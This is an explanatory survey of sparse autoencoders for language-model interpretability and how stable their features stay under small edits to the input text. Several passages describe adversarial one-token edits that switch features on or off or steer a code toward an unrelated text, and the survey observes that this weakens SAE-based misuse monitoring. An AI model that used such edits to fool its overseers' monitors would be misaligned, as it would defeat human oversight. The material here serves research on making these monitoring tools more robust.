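# Training sparse autoencoders and similar interpretability tools to resist input perturbations

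## What a sparse autoencoder does and what robustness means for it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. The larger network, usually a language model, turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers at every layer, and these numbers mean little individually. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. People can often tell what a component represents, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Researchers use the components to explain what a model does, watch for concepts such as deception, and change the model's behaviour.

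All of these uses assume that text with the same meaning will activate the same components. Small changes in wording often break that assumption, so several groups have tried to make the components more stable during training by adding terms to the SAE's loss or restricting its structure. Whether these changes are worthwhile depends on how much more stable the components become and how much less accurately the SAE reconstructs the model's activations.

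### From activation to code

The vector that the underlying model holds at one layer for one token is an activation, written $h$. Its individual coordinates tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: according to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. A decomposition with only as many directions as the activation has coordinates would then have too few to go round, so an SAE has many more. (The case against single neurons is itself under review: Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reconsider them as units of analysis, having found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.)

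The underlying model stays frozen while the SAE learns two maps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder computes one score per feature, and the selection rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. What remains is the code $z$, and the features with non-zero values in it form the active set. Each feature also has a direction, its column in $W_{dec}$, usually of length one. The decoder multiplies every direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get $\hat{h}$, the reconstruction of $h$. Training minimises

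$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)\,\big],$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two.

In a toy example, an activation has three coordinates, $h = (3.0,\ 1.1,\ 4.0)$, and an SAE has four features with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$. The encoder uses the same directions, has zero biases, and keeps the two highest scores. The scores are 3.0, 1.1, 4.0 and $0.8\times3.0+0.6\times1.1=3.06$. The encoder therefore keeps features 3 and 4, so the code is $(0,\ 0,\ 4.0,\ 3.06)$ and the decoder returns roughly $(2.45,\ 1.84,\ 4.0)$. The squared error is 0.85 and the squared length of $h$ is 26.2, so two features recover about 97% of the vector's squared length.

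### Selection rules and the usual measures

The original sparse autoencoders for language models use ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and an L1 penalty equal to the sum of the feature values. Shrinking the values lowers this penalty even when the same features stay active, so the penalty biases the values downward.

TopK, the rule in the toy case, keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each activation. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, where they used it on images and trained on reconstruction error alone. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model version that applies a ReLU after the selection, so a feature can rank among the top $k$ and still end at zero if its score is negative.

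BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $b$ activations, so some activations may use more features than others. After training, a single global threshold replaces this selection, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold for each feature from the start of training and passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. Its penalty counts active features instead of summing their values.

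A Matryoshka SAE keeps one of these selection rules but changes the reconstruction term. It fixes nested groups of features, each containing the one before, and requires every group to reconstruct the activation without using later features. In the notation of *VFUSE* (2026), the loss is $\sum_i w_i\|h-\hat{h}^{(i)}\|^2$, where $\hat{h}^{(i)}$ uses only the features of group $i$. This pushes general features into the early groups. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on the language model Gemma-2-2B in which nesting cut feature absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. The comparison concerned words and their first letters, and did not measure robustness to input edits.

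The rules also differ in what can switch a feature off. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that under ReLU and JumpReLU a feature is active on one side of a fixed flat boundary in activation space, so whether it is active depends only on its own score. Under TopK, a feature is active only if its score is among the k highest, so it can switch off because another feature's score rose.

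Transcoders and crosscoders have most of the same components as SAEs. A transcoder takes the input of one of the model's sublayers and predicts that sublayer's output, so it approximates a computation rather than a single activation vector. A crosscoder's features read from and write to several layers at once.

Three quantities describe how well such a tool has fitted. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction recovers,

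$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{h}$ the average activation; SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 65% at each of three sizes. L0 is the average number of active features per activation, which was two in the toy case. A dead feature is one that never activates, and it takes up room in the dictionary while contributing nothing. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of features can die in very wide TopK SAEs, and that an auxiliary loss, together with a careful starting point for the weights, held the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features. None of the three quantities settles whether the features match anything the model itself uses.

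### What the loss leaves out

The standard loss is computed for each activation $h$ separately and then averaged. It penalizes the reconstruction error of $h$ and the density of its code $z$. No term compares $z$ with $z'$, the code of an activation $h'$ from a slightly different text.

Lowering the second coordinate of the toy activation from 1.1 to 0.9, a shift of about 4% of the vector's length, shows the effect of that omission. The scores become 3.0, 0.9, 4.0 and 2.94. Feature 1 replaces feature 4 as one of the two active features, and the code becomes $(3.0,\ 0,\ 4.0,\ 0)$. The squared error falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. An L1 penalty, if the loss included one, would depend on the sum of the feature values, which falls only from 7.06 to 7.00. A person reading the features would therefore see a different account of the token, even though neither the squared error nor the L1 penalty would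 change much.

The selection rules don't fill this gap either. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each exactly solve a small optimisation problem, which is to minimise the distance from the scores plus a sparsity penalty. These penalties depend on how many features are active or how large their values are, and don't take neighbouring inputs into account. TopK and BatchTopK enforce sparsity themselves, so their training loss has no explicit sparsity penalty, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) writes as $S=0$. Reconstruction error is then the only main term left.

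Good reconstruction does give some indirect protection. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\hat{h}-\hat{h}'\| \le \|h-h'\| + \|h-\hat{h}\| + \|h'-\hat{h}'\|,$$

so if both errors are small and the activations are close, the two reconstructions must be close too. But this bounds the sum of the features and leaves open which features make it up. Even the bound on the sum is loose at ordinary error levels: in the toy case the activation moves by 0.2 and the reconstruction by 1.9.

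Makhzani and Frey argued, more hopefully, that if the directions in the dictionary overlap very little, only one sparse combination can come near a given input, and the active features should stay roughly the same under a small amount of noise. Their theorem makes the condition precise when a true sparse code exists. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions, and let $z_1$ and $z_k$ be the largest and smallest active values. The encoder finds the right $k$ features whenever $k\mu \le z_k/(2z_1)$, where the right-hand side is at most one half.

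The toy dictionary misses the condition, with $k\mu$ at 1.6, and realistic dictionaries miss it too. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives a bound showing that $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least $d(d-m)/m$. The narrowest and sparsest SAE in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues had 3,072 features and $k=32$, on GPT-2 activations of 768 numbers. At that size some pair of directions must overlap by at least 0.031, which puts $k\mu$ at 1.0 or more, twice the limit. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so missing it doesn't prove an SAE unsteady, but we can't assume that an SAE is steady because it fits well.

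The question of training directly for robustness goes back to Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed that changing a single token could alter much of a code, and suggested that transcoders and crosscoders, which "similarly lack structural constraints or robustness-aware objectives during training", probably have the same weakness. They did not build such an objective, but suggested cleaning up the codes and isolating the reliable signals in them.

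### Three things that go by the name of robustness

For Li and colleagues, robustness is about changed inputs. Given a text $x$ with code $z$, they look for the edited text $x'$ that changes the code most while staying within a small edit distance:

$$\max_{x'} \; d_z(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

Here $d_x$ counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and $d_z$ is some measure of how far two codes differ. The smaller this maximum, the more robust the SAE. The definition assumes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, that a small edit makes a proportionally small change in meaning. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but inserting the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

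In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) have a language model write new texts that share the semantic properties of the texts on which a feature fires, then check whether the feature fires again. This avoids counting edits. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to paraphrases, but acknowledge a difficulty with meaning-based tests, which is that some features track spelling or syntax and should stop firing when a text is paraphrased.

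An SAE can also be stable without being useful. One that returned the same code for every text would pass any of these tests perfectly, and a dead feature is stable only because it never activates. Stability scores therefore mean little without the explained variance and the number of live features.

Two other properties are often called robustness too. One is transfer to new kinds of data, such as applying a detector fitted on one kind of text to another. Shi and colleagues cite tests of this kind in which detectors built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. The other is seed stability, the extent to which two training runs that differ only in their random seed learn the same features. Results on seed stability vary with the training objective and how the runs are initialized.

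None of these properties implies the others. Two training runs could learn identical dictionaries, yet the same feature could stop activating in both when a synonym replaces a word. An SAE could produce the same features for every paraphrase of a news story and still be useless on program code. A method called "robust" or "stable" may never have been tested on edited text, so it helps to check which property was measured.

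### The chain from text to code

An edit reaches the features in two steps. The underlying model turns the changed text $x'$ into a shifted activation $h'$, and the SAE turns $h'$ into a changed code $z'$:

$$x \to x' \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \to h' \quad\Rightarrow\quad z \to z'.$$

A changed code alone isn't enough to tell which step caused the change. The activation may have moved a long way, in which case the new features may accurately describe a real change in the model's response. Or it may have moved very little, as in the toy case, and the SAE turned that small shift into a different list of features. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training linear classifiers on the activations to detect a broad concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The classifiers worked almost as well after the edits. This suggests that the SAE is the weak step, but the evidence is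 limited because a classifier for one broad concept can keep working while much else in the activation changes.

A training objective can act at either step. Adding noise to activations, or masking parts of them, acts on the step from activation to code, but whoever runs the training has to guess what realistic shifts look like. Training on pairs of texts with the same meaning avoids this guesswork because the underlying model produces the shift, but someone has to supply the pairs. A penalty or constraint on the weights limits how much the SAE can magnify a shift from any source. Worst-case training searches for the most damaging change, either to the text or directly to the activation, and trains against it. Another option is to leave the SAE's objective alone and make the underlying model steadier, so that $h'$ stays closer to $h$. The SAE then describes the retrained model, which may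 not be the one people wanted to understand.

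## How much features change under small edits to the text

In tests of SAEs on three language models, Li and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) showed that replacing one token in a short text can change most of the leading features in its code, if the token is chosen for that purpose. They also found that substituting an ordinary synonym displaces about 30% of the leading features, which matters more to anyone using SAEs on everyday text. How bad these figures are depends on how much each edit changed the meaning and how far it moved the underlying model's activation. Both are harder to measure than the change in the code.

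### From a change of meaning to a change of tokens

Li and colleagues suppose that an ideal function $f_c$, which nobody can observe, assigns every text its true concepts and their strengths. In a perfect SAE, a text's code and its true concepts would determine each other. An SAE can fall short by giving very different codes to texts that mean nearly the same thing, or nearly the same code to unrelated texts.

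Since nobody can search a space of true concepts, they edit texts instead and assume that the number of edited tokens tracks the change in meaning:

$$L_1\, d_x(x,x') \;\le\; d_c\big(f_c(x), f_c(x')\big) \;\le\; L_2\, d_x(x,x').$$

Here $d_x$ counts token edits, $d_c$ is the distance between the true concepts of the two texts, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. A function that obeys both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. Under this assumption, looking for similar meanings with different codes becomes the maximisation given earlier. Looking for different meanings with similar codes becomes

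$$\min_{x_2} \; d_z(z, z_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x, x_2) \ge \delta,$$

a search for a text many edits away whose code is almost the same.

The assumption is least helpful for the one-token edits used in the experiments. For these edits $d_x = 1$, so the formula only places the change in meaning between $L_1$ and $L_2$. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a clinical note in which "3 doses" becomes "8 doses", and $L_2$ has to be large enough to cover that edit. A perfect synonym changes no meaning, which would require $L_1$ to be zero, but under the assumption it can't be. The bounds therefore have to span everything from almost no change to a dosing error, which gives little guidance on how far a code should move.

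### One-token edits chosen to do damage

The experiments use JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. They draw on four datasets and pair each text with an unrelated one: harmful instructions from AdvBench with benign prompts, business headlines from AG News with sports headlines, positive sentences from SST2 with negative ones, and generated sentences about art with generated sentences about science. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs whose codes initially shared less than 30% of their top features (35% for the smaller Gemma). The texts are short. Headlines are 5 to 10 tokens long, so a single token can make up a fifth of the text.

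They append "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read only the activation at the last token, where the model should be about to name the topic.

An untargeted edit tries to move the code away from that of the original text. A targeted edit tries to move it toward the code of the unrelated partner. Li and colleagues apply both aims to the whole code and to single features. For the whole code they score concept overlap,

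$$\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in $z$, and $k$ is the number of features active on the partner text. In the toy case from the previous section, the active set went from features 3 and 4 to features 1 and 3, an overlap of 50%. For a single feature, the edit succeeds if it switches the feature on or off as intended.

The researchers searched for a damaging replacement at every position in the text and a damaging token to add at the end, then averaged the results over all these positions. The formal definition is based on the single worst edit anywhere in the text, so these averages understate the worst-case change.

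The main results are for an SAE with 131,000 features at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, on AdvBench. The other models and datasets show similar trends. An untargeted edit left a feature overlap of roughly 20 to 30% with the original text. For instance, replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" cut the overlap to 23.8%. Targeted edits nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target text. In one of the more effective cases, changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with a sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%.

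Over 60% of the individual features selected could be manipulated, and about 90% could be switched off. Only attempts to switch on the features with the lowest values for a text consistently failed, probably because many of those features are dead. The tests also included features with clear published descriptions, one of which fires on verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched that feature off at "hurled".

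Many of these edits are not small in the everyday sense. A headline about "Office UITableView" is strange, and an accurate description of it might well include some features for program code. The experiments show that someone who controls one token can control many of the features an SAE detects, which is a serious problem for using SAEs to monitor a model for misuse. They are weaker evidence about how SAE features behave when nobody is trying to disturb them.

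### Ordinary edits

To measure how much features change under small edits, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The feature overlap with the original was 73.4% and 70.9% for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 71.5% and 68.7% for two on Gemma 2 9B, and 66.2% for the SAE on Llama 3 8B. At its best, a targeted attack reached an overlap with an unrelated text that was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap after a synonym replacement.

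The same synonyms flipped none of the selected single features, even though they caused a 30% loss of overlap. The test tried to switch off only the features with the highest values for the text and to switch on only those with the lowest, and both groups are far from the point at which a feature switches. The turnover must have happened among the features in between, which the test did not sample.

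Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a wider range of harmless edits on 27 SAEs from eight language models. They altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and compared the codes at the same word before and after. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.78 after a word swap and 0.69 after a punctuation change. This ratio fell to between 0.36 and 0.39 when they put an irrelevant sentence or a competing task in front of the prompt, or wrapped the prompt in an instruction or a format label. The share of originally active features that switched off, a measure closer to concept overlap, was 13% after a word swap, 19% after a punctuation change, and 45 to 49% after added context or a wrapper.

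Word swaps changed the features less than Li and colleagues reported, perhaps because Mei and Ma measured the features at a word inside the original prompt instead of at the end of an appended instruction. Edits such as adding a comma after "tickets" displaced more features, on average, than edits such as replacing "Maya" with "Olivia", which is odd if features are supposed to reflect meaning.

The large effect of added context is easier to defend, because a language model's activation at a word depends on everything before it. When Mei and Ma stopped the small model Pythia-70M from attending to the added text, more than 90% of the feature response disappeared. At least part of the change is also systematic, since features that moved consistently under one set of variants moved in the same direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool.

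Balogh measured how far six types of edit move the whole code, as a fraction of its length. The table gives the averages for standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, with 50 sentence pairs per type.

| Edit | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.073 | 0.342 | 0.379 |
| Word order | 0.043 | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| Different content word | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.269 |
| Typo | 0.067 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
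| Synonym | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| Different number | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.111 |

Negation moves the code furthest in all three models, so the codes respond to meaning. But a typo moves the code two to three times as far as a changed number, and even a synonym moves it further than a changed number. Counting edits would miss this, as would any test that treats every movement of the code as a fault. A code that moves only slightly can still hold the information. Balogh trained a classifier to read the dose from the code, and it did so perfectly on all three models.

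### Is the SAE or the model responsible?

Li and colleagues attribute the feature changes to the SAE because they conclude that the attacks left the model's internal representations largely intact. Their evidence comes from the classifiers mentioned in the previous section. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to detect one broad concept: a harmful request, business news, positive sentiment, or art and the humanities. Every classifier was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 adversarially edited texts, the rate of missed detections rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest rise for sentiment in the smaller Gemma model.

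Mei and Ma trained a similar classifier on the SAE codes themselves, which gives a way to test that inference. The classifier separated harmful from benign prompts using two of the 27 SAEs, one on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. The scores were 0.94 and 0.92 on unedited prompts and stayed above 0.90 under all six types of edit. These codes were therefore stable by the standard that Li and colleagues apply to activations, even though edits of the same types replaced a large part of the active set across the 27 SAEs. A classifier's score can evidently stay high when an edit changes much of its input vector, and this may be true for activations as well as codes.

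The comparison is inexact because Mei and Ma did not choose their edits to do damage, and 4.2 to 9.5% of the classifier's individual decisions changed. Still, the comparison greatly weakens the claim that the activations remained stable.

There are other reasons to doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks barely affected the model. They counted only missed concepts, so a classifier that had shifted toward answering "yes" to everything would have passed. They read activations only at the last token, so activations at all the other positions could have changed by any amount without being detected. They also suggest that untargeted attacks do more damage in deeper layers because minor edits can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. That may well be right, but it is in tension with their conclusion.

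Better evidence against the SAE comes from Balogh, who trained classifiers to detect negation from either Qwen 2.5's activations or an SAE's code. On sentence templates not used in training, the AUROC was 1.00 using the activations and 0.85 using the standard SAE's code, so the SAE lost some information that the model had represented clearly. However, this is only one distinction in one model, and it concerns lost information, whereas the attacks concern features that change when they should not.

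A more direct test would divide the relative change in the SAE's code by the relative change in the activation. A ratio well above one would mean that the SAE magnified the shift. Balogh defines this ratio but uses it to compare edits with one another. Li and colleagues don't report it, so their results don't show how much of the turnover in features began inside the language model.

### Whether a feature fires again on similar text

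Someone who relies on a single feature, such as one for harmful requests, wants to know whether it will fire the next time its concept appears. Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic made an early attempt to measure this in a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts already matched to features, including brain science and transit infrastructure. The matching features mostly did not fire, even on snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant. For example, the brain-science feature did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back.

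That looks like very poor sensitivity, but the labels may explain part of it. A person chose "brain science" to summarize the texts on which a feature fires, and the feature may respond to something narrower. The Anthropic researchers found other features that fired on some of the missed passages, so several features may share one broad concept.

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the label. For each feature, they collect 15 excerpts on which it fires, including the ten strongest examples in a sample of two million tokens. They show these to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for new texts that keep whatever the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways. Feature sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which the feature fires. In early trials, adding a written description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions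 were too general.

The method depends on the generated texts being similar to the feature's real examples. Human annotators checked this by rating 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features, mixed with control texts, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. The sample is small and at least one annotator was an author, but the result suggests that most of the failures were due to the features rather than the generated texts.

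In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. The interpretability score was automated, and scores of this kind measure how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from a written description of it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity. These 82 are about 6% of the interpretable features in the sample, but a user who picks a feature for its clear description cannot easily tell whether it is one of them.

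High sensitivity doesn't prove that a feature follows a concept, since new texts on the same theme often repeat the same words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to mark reasoning, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45 and 90% of the candidates fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining candidates, they found non-reasoning texts that switched the features on and paraphrases of real reasoning that switched them off. A feature tied to a few words could do well on Tian and colleagues' test and still fail when someone rewords the text.

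Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline held after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they compared on smaller dictionaries, including Matryoshka SAEs. In the synonym results, the wider of the two SAEs on each Gemma model also had the lower overlap. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive features.

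The real decline may be steeper. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that was too rare to give 15 examples, or that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its examples after the researchers shortened them to excerpts. The short-excerpt filter removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 features and 79% at a width of a million. The filters left common features that need little context, and they were more selective in wider SAEs.

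How strongly a feature fires on the example texts also helps explain why average sensitivity can be around 0.9 when a single synonym removes about 30% of the top features. Tian and colleagues start mostly from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. Concept overlap, by contrast, counts every feature in the top set equally, including those that barely made the cutoff. Huang and colleagues give examples from TopK SAEs of features that ranked just inside the cutoff on one text and dropped out on its paraphrase.

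## Why a small shift switches features on and off

A feature's score is a linear function of the activation, so we can calculate exactly how far the activation must move before the feature switches on or off. This distance depends on the feature's margin and the encoder's weights. Training can change both, although changing one often changes the other.

### The distance to a flip

Let $w_i$ be the row of $W_{enc}$ that produces the score of feature $i$, so that $a_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i$. In a TopK SAE, suppose that feature $i$ is among the top $k$ and feature $j$ is not. If the activation shifts by $\delta$, the lead of $i$ over $j$ becomes

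$$(a_i - a_j) + (w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta.$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the shift reduces the lead by at most $\|w_i-w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$. Feature $i$ therefore stays ahead of feature $j$ for every shift shorter than

$$r_{ij} = \frac{a_i - a_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

No better bound exists, because a shift of exactly this length in the direction of $w_j - w_i$ produces a tie. The set of top $k$ features stays the same under any shift shorter than the smallest $r_{ij}$ over all pairs with one feature inside the top $k$ and one outside it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves the same bound for image classifiers, where classes compete for the highest score.

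A JumpReLU feature competes only with its own threshold $\theta_i$. An active feature stays on for every shift shorter than

$$r_i = \frac{a_i - \theta_i}{\|w_i\|},$$

and an inactive one stays off for every shift shorter than $(\theta_i - a_i)/\|w_i\|$. Setting $\theta_i=0$ gives the distance for ReLU, and one shared threshold gives the distance for BatchTopK after training.

The margin alone doesn't determine the flip distance. Doubling every encoder weight and bias in a TopK SAE doubles all the margins, but it also doubles the denominators, so every flip distance stays the same. If the biases are zero, $a_i - a_j$ is $(w_i-w_j)\cdot h$, and $r_{ij}$ divided by the length of $h$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $w_i - w_j$. A flip is close when this angle is close to 90°, so the activation gives very little evidence about which of the two features describes it better.

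This complicates one of Steunou and colleagues' arguments. They say that sparse weights make a classifier more robust because they shrink the denominator. The same weights also produce the margin in the numerator, so the argument works only if the margin holds up as the weights shrink. (Their "sparse" refers to weights that are mostly zero, not to sparse codes.)

### A shift of one per cent

In this example, a TopK SAE with $k=2$ and three features receives the activation $h = (9.8,\ 2.0,\ 0.05)$, whose length is almost exactly 10. The feature directions are $(1,\,0,\,0)$, $(0,\ 0.9992,\ 0.04)$ and $(0,\ 0.9992,\ -0.04)$. As in the earlier toy case, the encoder uses the same directions and has no biases. Features 2 and 3 are near-duplicates, with an overlap of 0.997.

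Feature 2 leads feature 3 by 0.004, and their weights differ by 0.08, so the flip distance is $0.004/0.08 = 0.05$, or 0.5% of the activation's length. Changing the third coordinate from 0.05 to −0.05 is a shift of 0.1, or 1% of that length.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (9.8, 2.0, 0.05) | (9.8, 2.0, −0.05) |
| Scores | 9.8, 2.0004, 1.9964 | 9.8, 1.9964, 2.0004 |
| Active set | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
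| Code (rounded) | (9.8, 2.0, 0) | (9.8, 0, 2.0) |
| Reconstruction (rounded) | (9.8, 2.0, 0.08) | (9.8, 2.0, −0.08) |
| Squared error | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The reconstruction moves by 0.16, or 1.6% of the activation's length, and the squared error doesn't change. The code moves by 2.83, which is 28 times the shift. In the earlier toy case, the two swapped features pointed in different directions, so the reconstruction moved a long way. Here, even a training penalty on changes in the reconstruction would be close to zero.

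The swap matters more for some uses than for others. Features with nearly identical directions may well have similar descriptions, so a person reading the list might not mind which one appears. But a monitor that tracks only feature 2 loses its signal.

### From the worst case to the likely case

The flip distance $r_{ij}$ is measured along the most damaging direction. In the example, a shift of 0.1 along the first or second coordinate would not have changed the active set. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random shift typically has about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so random noise would need to be roughly 28 times as long as $r_{ij}$ to typically move the activation that far toward a particular flip. But an activation can have many pairs of features near the cutoff, and text edits don't shift the activation at random.

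Huang and colleagues turn the margin into a probability. They write the margin as $m_i = a_i - c_i$, where $c_i$ is whatever boundary the feature has to clear: the best score outside the top $k$ for an active TopK feature, or the learned threshold for JumpReLU. If a paraphrase changes the margin by $\eta_i$, the feature drops out when $\eta_i < -m_i$. Treating $\eta_i$ as roughly normal, with average $\bar\eta_i$ and standard deviation $\rho_i$, gives

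$$\Pr[\text{drop}] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_i + \bar\eta_i}{\rho_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicts that features with smaller margins drop out more often, provided the paraphrases disturb all the features to a similar degree, and the drop rates that Huang and colleagues measured do fall steadily as the margin grows.

With $\bar\eta_i = 0$, a feature right at the cutoff would drop out half the time. The measured rate for the features nearest the cutoff is above half, which suggests that $\bar\eta_i$ is negative for them. Regression to the mean could explain this, since the test starts with features that fired on the original text, and some of them fired partly because of its particular wording.

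For one fixed competitor $j$, the spread of the change also follows from the weights. If the shifts caused by paraphrasing have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\rho_i^2 = (w_i-w_j)^\top\,\Sigma\,(w_i-w_j).$$

So the direction of $w_i - w_j$ matters as well as its length. Two features can have very different weights and still keep their order if the weights differ in directions that paraphrases rarely disturb.

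### Smooth changes and jumps

While the active set stays the same, the code changes smoothly. Let $W_A$ hold the encoder rows of the active features. The active values then change by $W_A\delta$, so

$$\|z'-z\| \le \|W_A\|\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $\|W_A\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the example this factor is 1, and if features 1 and 2 had stayed active, the code could have moved by at most 0.1. The rest of the 2.83 came from the swap.

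How abruptly a feature switches on or off depends on the selection rule. A ReLU feature's value reaches zero as it switches off, so it doesn't jump. A JumpReLU feature drops from its threshold $\theta_i$ straight to zero. In a TopK SAE, one feature leaves with a value close to the cutoff score $c$ and another enters with about the same value, so the code jumps by about $\sqrt{2}\,c$. With $c = 2$, this gives the jump of 2.83 in the example.

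A ReLU encoder has a finite Lipschitz constant of at most $\|W_{enc}\|$. TopK and JumpReLU encoders generally have no finite Lipschitz constant, because two activations on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close while their codes stay a fixed distance apart. Limiting the size of the encoder weights limits the smooth part of the change and may make boundary crossings rarer, but it can't remove these jumps.

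ReLU's advantage here is that a tiny shift changes feature values only slightly. A feature can still appear or disappear, but only when its value is close to zero. A measure that gives every active feature equal weight will count that appearance or disappearance as a full change.

### Why the cutoff gets crowded

If the features in a dictionary barely overlapped, those present in an activation would score high, the rest near zero, and the cutoff would fall in the wide gap between them. Overlap fills this gap because an absent feature still picks up some score from those present. Makhzani and Frey's condition would keep the two groups apart, but realistic dictionaries overlap too much to meet it.

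That condition allows for all the overlaps adding up in the least helpful way, which would be unusual. A rough calculation with random overlaps is more informative. Suppose an activation is the sum of 32 features, each with value 1, and the dictionary has 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. The root-mean-square overlap is then at least 0.031, so the interference from 32 active features behaves like noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{32}\times 0.031 \approx 0.18$. The highest score among the roughly 3,000 absent features would then be around 0.6, and so would the lowest score among the 32 present features. The two groups therefore meet at the cutoff, even with the smallest average overlap that geometry allows and equally strong active features. Real dictionaries overlap more and real features vary in strength, which should make the problem worse. However, a trained encoder doesn't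 have to use the decoder's directions and can learn to cancel some of the interference.

The same calculation suggests that $k$ matters more than width. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 doubles the interference. Raising the width from 3,072 to 12,288 only increases the minimum root-mean-square overlap from 0.031 to 0.035, although it also adds candidates for the top $k$. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that near-ties at the cutoff became much more common as $k$ grew but not as the dictionary widened. Interference may not be the only reason near-ties increase with $k$. Huang and colleagues also report that the $k$th highest score is often negative when $k$ is large, so the top $k$ may extend well past the features that are present and include many closely spaced low scores.

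### Guarantees from sparse coding

Before SAEs, researchers in sparse coding had worked out when a sparse code survives a small change. They studied codes that solve an optimisation problem for each input, known as the Lasso:

$$\varphi(h) = \arg\min_z \ \tfrac12\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

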